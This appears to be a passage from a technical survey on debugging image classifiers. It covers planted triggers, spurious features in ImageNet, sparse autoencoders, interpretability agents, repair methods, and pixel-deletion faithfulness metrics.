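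Results differ widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With the adjusted generator, 98% of people identified the fork, but with the retrained generator only 1% did. Combining the methods raised the overall result only from 47% to 49%, which is not a statistically significant gain. If people had seen only the most helpful method for each trigger, the average would have been 72%, but in practice nobody knows in advance which method that is. The less helpful images also seem to distract people. For a strawberry patch, 69% were right with the retrained generator alone and 35% with all nine methods.

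Casper and colleagues also gave the test to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method, so it could not replace people.

The test is easier than real debugging because an engineer has no list of eight options to choose from, and because planted associations tend to be unusually strong. But the researchers also ran SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18, without planted triggers, and found faults from normal training. For example, pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network label the image "carton". SNAFUE tests its natural patches by pasting them into photographs, so each success also confirms by intervention that the patch changes the network's output. The search can still miss a fault. When the researchers added the four planted patches to the collection, SNAFUE ranked only two of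 them among its top ten.

### Four secret triggers

The network also had four secret triggers, all natural objects, which outside teams tried to identify in a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two used a retrained image generator and also set a record on the original 12 triggers.

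The other successful entry, TextCAVs, synthesised no images. It is a form of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept, because it uses CLIP to turn the name into a direction in the classifier's activations. A language model supplied a long list of candidate concepts, and TextCAVs picked out those that mattered more to the altered network than to an ordinary ImageNet network. The list partly removes the need for someone to think of the concept first, but the comparison requires a second network without the fault, which an engineer may not have.

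A third team found three of the four triggers with feature visualisation under deliberately weak constraints. They argue that stronger constraints can produce plausible details that the network never learned. Even so, the ordinary features of a class tended to crowd out the trigger in their images. The style triggers remained unsolved.

### Changing the picture and keeping the behaviour

A synthesised image can also misrepresent the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the visualisations showed unrelated pictures but the outputs for photographs barely changed.

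One method takes a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. The researchers trained a detector $E$ that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise or a synthesised image. With a large constant $k$, the new unit is in essence

$$A = \text{ReLU}(F + kE - k) + \text{ReLU}(D - kE)$$

Suppose $k$ is 100 and a photograph of feathers gives $F = 5$ and $D = 0$. Then the first term is 5 and the second is 0, so the new unit responds as $F$ would. During feature visualisation $E$ is 0, which makes the first term 0 and leaves only $D$, so the software draws a donut.

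Geirhos and colleagues did this for every class of Inception-V1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Their second method needs no detector, because synthesised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. They gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay inactive below the activation levels typical of synthesised images. All 512 visualisations in one layer became nearly identical, and accuracy did not change.

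Researchers have also altered models so that Grad-CAM, gradient methods, LIME and SHAP produce misleading attribution maps. Someone has to make such changes deliberately, so this matters less to an engineer who trusts the model's source than to a regulator.

### Do synthesised images take the same path as photographs?

The altered networks process photographs and synthesised images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether this also happens in an unaltered Inception-V1. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation $r$ between the activations for two images and calculated

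$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ compares a photograph with a visualisation of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs of different classes. If the three correlations are 0.32, 0.5 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.1. A value of 1 would mean that the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of its class.

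The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, the activations for a synthesised cat differed from those for a photographed cat about as much as the activations for a photographed pizza did. Some difference is harmless in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the difference extended to layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

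The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They tested one network, using only the standard wave-based method, which also did no better than guessing on the planted triggers. They did not test images made by a generator, which helped people more.

They also prove a limit on every method of this type. Feature visualisation finds the image with the highest score, and sometimes the one with the lowest, but a user can infer little from these two images about the scores in between. Suppose one network's bird score is 0.9 times the amount of beak plus 0.1 times the amount of sky, with both amounts between 0 and 1, and another network has the two weights swapped. Both give their highest score to an image full of beak and sky, and their lowest to an image with neither. Yet a photograph of empty sky scores 0.1 on the first network and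 0.9 on the second.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm a suspicion, and looking at real photographs as well.

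## Spurious features in ordinary ImageNet classifiers

Two studies searched ImageNet for faults that nobody had planted, using both real photographs and synthesised images. In each study, the researchers took the network's internal features that contributed most to a class, showed people what activated each feature, and asked them whether that was part of the object.

### Labelling a class's most important neurons

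In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-50. To measure a neuron's importance for a class, they averaged its activation over the training photographs that the network assigned to that class, then multiplied the average by the neuron's weight in the class score. They kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs.

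Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, maps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it more (a form of feature visualisation). The majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 neurons, across 93 classes. These included all five neurons for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

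The labeling took 5,800 answers from workers, but the labels apply to many more photographs than the workers saw. For each spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training photographs of the class that activated it most. Workers compared the five with the highest activation to the five with the lowest, and for 152 of the 160 neurons, the majority agreed that the maps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

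The network was adversarially robust, meaning its training included images with small changes designed to fool it. Optimising an image for such a network tends to produce recognisable objects instead of noise. But robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, so the researchers had to check whether ordinary networks had the same faults.

They did this by adding random noise to the highlighted regions. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any region of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

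Water usually covers more of a photograph than a duck's head does, so adding noise to it puts more noise in the image, but the results were similar when Singla and Feizi made the total amount of noise roughly equal. A more serious limitation is that noise both hides the water and adds a texture that may resemble something else. Even if the network needs the water to recognise a drake, it may not classify an image of water alone as a drake.

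### Feeders and hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for features that make a classifier predict a class even when the object is absent. They analysed principal components, the directions in which a class's activations vary most, instead of single neurons.

Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight for class $k$ gives a list $\psi_k(x)$, whose entries add up to the class score apart from a constant. Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average list for the class's training photographs, $v_l$ the direction of component $l$, with length 1, and $s_l$ the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The component's contribution to the class score is

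$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \; v_l^{T}\bigl(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\bigr), \qquad S_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose there are two neurons, and the components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), whose entries sum to 1.4 and 0.2. In one photograph, the weighted activations are 4 and 2 above the class average. The first component contributes 1.4 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2) = 5.6, and the second contributes 0.2 × (0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2) = 0.4. These add up to 6, the amount by which the photograph's score exceeds the average. If the first component represents bird feeders, nearly all of that excess comes from the feeder.

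Neuhaus and colleagues also used a robust network. For each class, they synthesised an image for each of the 128 components with the most variance, and kept the ten images that the network assigned to the class most confidently. For each one, a machine learning researcher looked at the image, the five training photographs with the highest contribution from that component, and Grad-CAM maps. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the object, the photographs all contained that thing, and the maps highlighted it.

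Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Computation was the larger task, with 200 optimisation steps for each of 128,000 images. At 32 milliseconds per step, that would take more than nine days if the software handled one image at a time, but it can process many together.

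One spurious feature was the bird feeder in the class "hummingbird". A feeder is visible in about 15% of the class's training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. The synthesised image showed a feeder and no bird.

To confirm the fault, the researchers sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by the feeder component's contribution. They checked the top 625 that the robust network had labelled "hummingbird" and kept the 77 that contained no hummingbird but received the same label from three ordinary networks. Many of these showed red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate, so the researchers added pictures of feeders from Flickr. Some of the added pictures showed bees sitting on the feeder, and all four networks labelled these "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

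For "freight car", the same procedure found 179 photographs that showed graffiti but no freight car. Earlier searches based on single neurons had missed both features. The most important neurons for a class often respond to similar photographs, whereas principal components are orthogonal and pick out more varied groups.

Real photographs avoid the artefacts that noise or editing can introduce. However, the researchers selected these photographs because the networks misclassified them, so the photographs show that the mistake happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

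To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, including a photograph if at least two of the four networks made the mistake. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it gives the class a higher confidence in a photograph of that class than in one with only the spurious feature. The average AUC was 0.630 for the robust network and between 0.803 and 0.882 for three ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The robust network's score is low partly because they used its mistakes to choose the photographs.

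### Sparse autoencoders

A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, but it may represent more things than it has neurons. One neuron then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them by learning a longer list of directions. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe it, an encoder turns a layer's activations $e$ into a long list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

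$$z = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b)+c\bigr), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

In the basic version, training adjusts the two matrices and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises using many entries of $z$ at once. A learned feature is one entry of $z$ together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction the feature adds to the activations.

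Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0) for feeders, (0, 1) for red flowers and (0.6, 0.8) for graffiti. The decoder can rebuild the activations (3, 4) from 3 units of feeders and 4 of red flowers, or from 5 units of graffiti. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours graffiti alone. An engineer who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to both feeders and graffiti.

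The method doesn't alter the classifier, but the autoencoder needs its own training, and somebody has to work out what each of its thousands of features means. Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but their features weren't easy to describe. The researchers had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches, then use the description to predict the feature's activation on other images. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

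Standard measures of a feature's interpretability mostly didn't agree with this score or with one another. The scores may be low partly because the captions leave out visual detail. The evidence that the score matches human judgement is also limited, since it comes from only two features and 14 images. The correlation was 0.62, with an error range of 0.13 to 0.87.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, question the usual practice of naming a feature by looking at the photographs that activate it most. A feature that responds to pale tail feathers might represent their colour, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. The researchers raised and lowered this feature's activation and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image, in which the tail became whiter.

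They then gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one collection of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the most activating photographs, 73.0% when it also saw the least activating ones, and 74.8% when it saw the reconstructed images too. Part of the problem is that the features are hard to control. When the researchers altered a feature of individual patches and passed the reconstructed image back through the network, the feature changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

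The same doubt applies to the workers who labelled each neuron from its top five photographs, although they also had maps and altered images. For the hummingbirds, the photographs of feeders without birds are evidence that doesn't depend on naming the component correctly.

### Searching without human labels

In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) reduce human work by training a small model for each class to predict when the classifier is wrong. They flag a photograph if a map based on this model differs from the classifier's Grad-CAM map. The method flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the test images, but Dammu and Shah didn't measure how many of these flags reflected real faults.

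Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, searched for spurious features in a vision transformer without asking anyone to label them. Each layer of a transformer contains a small fully connected network. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of these networks from sparse features in the same and earlier layers. The transcoder's weights stay fixed after training, so they could calculate how strongly one feature feeds into another without running the network on each photograph. They multiplied the strength of each connection by how often the two features are active together.

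Removing the ten most strongly connected concepts for each of 50 classes lowered an ImageNet transformer's average accuracy on those classes from 70% to 44%, while removing random concepts lowered it only to 66%. The connections are therefore some evidence of which concepts the network uses.

The researchers suspect that a feature is a shortcut if it is strongly connected to the main concept of a class but is rarely active together with it in photographs of that class. With this rule, they found graffiti for "freight car" and feeders for "hummingbird".

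They show only those two classes, and both faults were already known. They don't report how many faults the rule missed or how many false alarms it raised. The rule seems likely to miss a feature that nearly always accompanies the object, such as the snow behind every wolf in the husky experiment, because frequent appearance counts as evidence that the feature is legitimate. Chen and colleagues combined photographs from three collections to reduce this problem, but it remains if all three have the same bias. A person still has to look at photographs to find out what a suspicious feature represents.

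### Agents that run their own experiments

Software can also generate hypotheses and test them. MAIA, introduced in 2024, is a multimodal language model that writes short programs to experiment on a vision network. It can retrieve the photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and record the network's response. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to name sparse autoencoder features, prompting it for a final answer after 25 rounds.

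Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step in which the agent checks its own conclusion. In one example, the agent concluded that a classifier recognises teddy bears by educational settings. To test this, a second language model writes descriptions of teddy bears in and out of such settings, an image generator draws them, and the classifier scores the images. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. Here, it found that images of a child playing with the bear scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

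Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance on an attribute. Each model combined an object detector with a detector for an attribute, such as a beach, and reduced the object's score if the attribute was missing. If the model cut the score to 30%, a bird that scored 0.9 on a beach would score 0.27 elsewhere. They report that the agent's conclusions improved with further rounds and were better than those of agents without the self-check. These planted faults are cleaner than learned ones because a separate program switches each one on or off.

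The agent also examined existing models and concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Both findings depend on generated images, and when a generator draws a pedestrian without a crosswalk, it may also change the person's size or pose. CLIP's reliance on the classroom may not be a fault, because a teacher's appearance rarely reveals the job.

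### Repairing the data

Once engineers know about a spurious feature, they can change the training set, as with the doctors and nurses. For ImageNet, this would mean checking every photograph in each affected class for the feature. Neuhaus and colleagues considered that infeasible, even though sorting the photographs by the component's contribution would speed up the check.

Another option is to give the spurious feature its own class. ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, three of the features that Neuhaus and colleagues found. One vision transformer trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes had an average AUC of 0.850 on their photographs and an ordinary accuracy of 81.1%. With pre-training on ImageNet-21k, these figures were 0.917 and 86.0%. The larger collection also contains many other photographs, so the extra classes may not explain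 the whole gain. The classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" were still strongly affected.

### Repairing the network

Engineers can also leave the photographs alone and add a penalty to the training objective. If $R$ is the region of the spurious feature and $S$ the class score, the simplest version minimises

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{p\in R}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

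Penalising the gradient inside a spurious region discourages the network from responding to small changes there, but someone has to outline the region in every training image. A variant called RR-ClArC needs no outlines because it penalises the gradient along a concept direction in one layer, like the directions used in TCAV.

RR-ClArC belongs to a family of artefact compensation methods that began with Anders and colleagues, who had searched ImageNet with SpRAy. One of their two methods adds the artefact's direction to activations from other classes and trains the network further, so that the artefact no longer predicts the class. The other needs no further training. It removes the direction from the activations whenever the network runs, along with any useful information that shares that direction.

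SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, also avoids retraining. It subtracts only the positive contributions of the spurious components $\mathcal{S}_k$ from the class score:

$$S_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = S_k(x) - \sum_{l\in\mathcal{S}_k}\max\bigl(\alpha_l(x),0\bigr)$$

If the photograph in the earlier example has a hummingbird score of 11, removing the feeder's contribution of 5.6 leaves 5.4. For other networks, the researchers find the direction that varies most closely with the original component across the training photographs and remove its contribution in the same way.

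Chen and colleagues tested their repair on Waterbirds, a dataset in which bird type correlates with background. They identified the features the network used on land and on water backgrounds, kept those common to both, and set the rest to their average activations.

| Repair | Measure on affected images | Before | After | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpuFix, robust ResNet-50 | Average AUC | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% to 56.8% |
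| SpuFix, VOLO-D5 (a transformer) | Average AUC | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1%, unchanged |
| Transcoder features, CLIP | Accuracy, waterbirds on land | 48% | 71% | 98% to 95% (landbirds on land) |

SpuFix helped the robust network most, but the test favoured that result because the researchers chose the photographs using the same components that SpuFix suppresses. For the ordinary ImageNet classifiers in their main comparison, SpuFix raised the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.025. It takes little effort to apply once the spurious features are known and reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but it leaves most of the classifiers' reliance on those features in place.

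The gain on Waterbirds is larger, and accuracy for waterbirds on land fell to 22% when random features were removed instead. However, the published comparison doesn't include birds on water, and suppressing water-specific features may have made the network worse at recognising waterbirds there.

### Repaired maps and repaired classifiers

An engineer might check a repair by making new attribution maps. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in the maps accompany changes in behaviour. They trained networks to detect smiles in photographs of faces where smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie or, in another test, a hat. They applied several repairs, then measured the relevance inside a rectangle around the necktie. To measure bias, they compared people with and without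 neckties on how often the network recognised real smiles and how often it reported a smile that wasn't there, then took the larger of the two differences.

RR-ClArC and a version of Anders and colleagues' retraining method both moved relevance away from the necktie and reduced the bias, although neither measures bias during training. Both also lowered accuracy. Further training with an explicit fairness objective gave the lowest bias but changed the overall pattern of the maps less than the first two methods did, so the size of the change in a map is a poor guide to how much bias a repair has removed. Another repair changed only the score at which the network reports a smile. This can't affect the maps, because they explain the score and not the cut-off.

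These results support using maps as a first check, but the study didn't edit neckties out of the photographs to see whether the predictions changed. The tumour networks described earlier give reason for caution, because training them to produce better-placed maps did not consistently make the maps more faithful.

A penalty on gradients can remove a spurious feature from a gradient map while the network still relies on that feature. In the earlier saturation example, the gradient is zero although the whole score depends on the input, so the penalty would also be zero. If that input is the amount of feeder in a photograph, a gradient map of the network trained with the penalty would leave the feeder blank, but a photograph of a feeder without a bird would still get the full score.

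## Deleting pixels to score faithfulness

A gradient map may leave the bird feeder blank even though the class score depends on it. If the score falls when the feeder is painted over, the map is wrong. Researchers have turned this check into a test that works on any map and doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular object first. It is the usual way to score faithfulness, and Akter, Kares and their colleagues used versions of it in the studies described earlier.

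For the deletion score, software ranks the pixels of a photograph by their attribution, replaces them with a baseline image in that order, and records the class score after each step. A steep early fall suggests that the map put the decisive pixels first. For the insertion score, the software starts from the baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map should make the class score rise early. Let $x_{-k}$ be the photograph with its $k$ highest-ranked pixels replaced, $x_{+k}$ the baseline image with those $k$ pixels restored, and $d$ the number of pixels. Then

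$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} S(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} S(x_{+k})$$

The deletion and insertion scores are each the area under a curve of class scores. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. Many studies use the class probability instead of the class score, and most replace a few per cent of the pixels at a time. With steps of 5%, scoring one map takes 20 forward passes.

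### A black tag and two baselines

Suppose a classifier adds 8 points to a photograph's "horse" score if there is a black tag in the corner and 2 points if there is a white horse. A photograph with both scores 10, and the meadow behind the horse has no effect. Method A ranks the tag first, then the horse, then the meadow. Method B ranks the horse first, then the meadow, then the tag, as it might if it gives black pixels no attribution. The table shows the class score as the three regions are deleted in each method's order.

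| Baseline and method | One region deleted | Two deleted | All deleted | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, method A | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8.67 | 9.33 |
| Black, method B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| Grey, method A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 9.33 |
| Grey, method B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5.33 | 4.67 |

Painting a black tag black changes nothing, so method B scores better on both measures with a black baseline. With a grey baseline, the class score drops sharply as soon as method A deletes the tag, and method A scores better on both. Method A is correct that the network relies on the tag. The grey baseline happens to give the right answer here, but it would fail in the same way for a classifier that relied on a grey tag.

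No standard baseline avoids the problem entirely. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues compare three in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024). Replacing a pixel with the average colour of the training photographs hardly changes it if it was already close to that colour. Random noise destroys more information but adds sharp specks that no real photograph contains. Blurring adds fewer specks, but large shapes can remain visible.

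### Unfamiliar images and favoured methods

One objection to these scores is that a photograph with half its pixels painted over resembles nothing in the training data. The class score may fall because the network used the deleted pixels to identify the class, or because the painted areas themselves affect its output.

*Back to the Baseline* scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50 using 11 baselines. At each step, it compared the network's activations with those for the most similar training photograph to measure how far the altered image was from the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it, but the ranking of the methods by deletion varied greatly with the baseline.

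The insertion ranking was more stable, but the researchers argue that this counts against it. Every insertion test starts from an image wholly unlike those the network was trained on, so the score may mostly reward maps that restore familiar content in the fewest steps. On a vision transformer, even the insertion ranking shifted somewhat.

Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by deleting at most 15% of the pixels. This keeps the images closer to real photographs, but the score depends only on the top of the ranking.

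A second objection is that a baseline favours methods that share its assumptions. This happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $x_p$ by a weight $w_p$ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by $w_p x_p$. The first pixel in the ranking stays deleted for all $d$ steps, the second for $d-1$ steps, and so on. If $(j)$ stands for the pixel in place $j$ of the ranking,

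$$\text{deletion} = S(x) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\, w_{(j)}\,x_{(j)}$$

For a linear model, the deletion score is lowest when pixels are deleted in decreasing order of $w_p x_p$, the pixel's weight times its value. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE all rank pixels in that order, so they get the best possible score.

Suppose instead that deletion darkens each pixel by a random amount that averages ½. The classifier's score then falls by $w_p/2$ on average, which depends only on the weight, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best faithfulness score. Take a bright pixel with a value of 1 and a weight of 3, and a dim one with a value of 0.2 and a weight of 10. Setting them to zero lowers the classifier's score by 3 and 2 points respectively, so the bright pixel should come first. Random darkening lowers it by an average of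 1.5 and 5 points, so the dim pixel should come first.

The published proof in *Back to the Baseline* uses noise that only brightens pixels. This noise raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the proof needs noise that only darkens pixels to conclude that the plain gradient is best. The main point still holds after this correction. For the same model and photograph, the baseline alone determines which methods look faithful.

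The researchers also looked for a better baseline. Among the existing ones, those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data. They used feature visualisation to synthesise an image that produces almost no activation in the layer before the class scores. This "empty" image looks different for every network, and it gave a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data than the existing baselines did. They couldn't check whether it also ranks explanation methods correctly, because nobody knew the correct ranking for these photographs.

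### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which retrains the classifier on altered images so that the altered test images resemble its training data.

1. Make an attribution map for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each photograph with a constant colour.
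3. Train a new network on the altered photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.

The new network is trained on images that contain the constant colour, so the colour itself should no longer cause errors. If accuracy still falls sharply, the deleted pixels were informative. Several well-known explanation methods did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels.

ROAR takes a lot of computation because every combination of explanation method and share of pixels removed needs its own training run. Comparing ten methods at five shares takes 50 runs, and repeating each run to average out chance takes several times as many.

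Gevaert and colleagues decided not to use ROAR because the retrained network isn't the one the maps explain. Suppose the classifier being debugged recognises horses only by the copyright tag, and a perfectly faithful map leads ROAR to delete the tag from every photograph. The new network can learn to recognise horses by their bodies instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the map gets a poor score. ROAR therefore measures how much information the pixels carry about the label, which may be far more than a particular network uses.

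The constant colour can also carry information. If a map highlights exactly the pixels that make up a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise.

### Filling the gaps plausibly

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) drops the retraining and changes how deleted pixels are filled in. Its method, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. In a row of pixels with the values 2, ?, ?, 8, the gaps become 4 and 6 before noise is added, since each is the average of the pixels beside it. This blurs the hole's outline, so its shape reveals less.

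With ROAD, the ranking of methods depended less on whether the test deleted the most or the least important pixels first. ROAD also reportedly requires up to 99% less computation than ROAR.

Filling deleted regions with plausible content works well for some faults and badly for others. When the test deletes a small black tag on a meadow, the filling replaces it with green, so the tag is gone, as the test requires. But when the test deletes part of a snowfield, the filling is white, so a classifier that predicts "wolf" from snow can still do so. *Back to the Baseline* raises this objection against image generators that fill gaps realistically. Such a generator replaces deleted snow with new snow, and it may fill the space left by a deleted dog with snow too.

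In a vision transformer, you can delete a patch without painting over it by blocking it in the attention calculation, so that no other patch receives information from it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares this attention masking with three fixed fillings on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention weights of all layers.

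| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, a random ranking scores almost as well as the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM. The black was darker than anything in the scans and probably disrupted the network so much that the order of deletion no longer mattered. Attention masking separates the methods clearly. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also trade first place, but their scores differ by at most 0.010, well within the margins of error, so this is weak evidence that the baseline changes the winner.

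The study used 116 test scans and a classifier that was right only 57% of the time. Attention masking is also specific to transformers. A convolutional network's filters need a value at every position, so deleted pixels have to be replaced with some value.

### Combining both orders

Deleting the least important pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in the opposite direction. With the same baseline, the two curves therefore enclose the same area. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, subtract one order from the other:

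$$\text{symmetric score} = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}$$

This takes twice as many forward passes as one score. With many small steps, a random ranking scores about zero on any baseline, because its two curves are the same on average. The subtraction removes the part of the score that comes from the baseline's general effect on the network. Blücher and colleagues found that the ranking of six methods changed with the baseline, and the symmetric score made that ranking more consistent.

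The symmetric score can't correct for a baseline that hides the decisive feature. In the horse example, methods A and B score 0.67 and 2.00 with the black baseline but 8.67 and −0.67 with the grey one, so the winner still changes. *Back to the Baseline* reports the same problem for real networks. Across 12 methods and 10 baselines, the symmetric ranking was about as unstable as the others. The paper suggests that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because they had tested only baselines that remove little information.

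### High scores by another route

A method can also earn a high score without explaining the prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, wrote a program that searches for the map with the highest insertion score for each photograph. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, its maps averaged 0.849, even though they were scattered patches that didn't look like explanations. The best of eleven established methods reached 0.566, and Grad-CAM reached 0.563.

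Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network still used the features behind its original prediction.

1. They ran the network on the unaltered photograph and switched off feature maps in its last block one at a time. At each step they chose the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, and they stopped when the probability had halved.
2. They repeated the insertion test with those feature maps switched off.
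3. They divided the new insertion score by the original one.

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the feature maps switched off}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}$$

For the established methods compared in this way, $\rho$ was between 0.38 and 0.46, so more than half of the score depended on the original features. For the optimised maps, $\rho$ was 0.82. Switching off the same number of random feature maps left about 99.5% of the score for every method, so damage to the network alone does not explain the loss.

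The optimised maps therefore restore pixels that lead the network to the right class mostly through other features, an effect Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. A similar search that started from an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class, made ResNet-50 predict the requested class in 97.1% of attempts.

The deletion score gives some warning that the optimised maps are misleading, because they scored 0.207, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139. But subtracting deletion from insertion gives 0.642 for the optimised maps and 0.424 for Grad-CAM, so this symmetric score would also have ranked the misleading maps first.

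To prevent rerouting, the researchers blocked every step of the search that would move an activation further from its value for the original photograph. The strictest version scored 0.590 for insertion, with a $\rho$ of 0.42, and its success with black images fell to 0.1%. It still beat the established methods on insertion, and it depended on the original features about as much as those methods did.

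The check also has limits. Switching off feature maps puts the network in a state that may never occur naturally, and no value of $\rho$ separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones. On a vision transformer, a version of the check that hides patches gave 0.453 for the optimised maps and 0.467 for AttnLRP, an established relevance method, so it didn't distinguish the two. Zhang and McMillan also didn't test whether plausible fillings such as ROAD's would make rerouting harder.

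### Training a network to maximise the score

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, reason that if good insertion and deletion scores mean a map is faithful, a method should aim for them directly. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to rank the pixels. During training, they keep a random number of the highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the image, and reward the second network if the classifier still predicts the original class.

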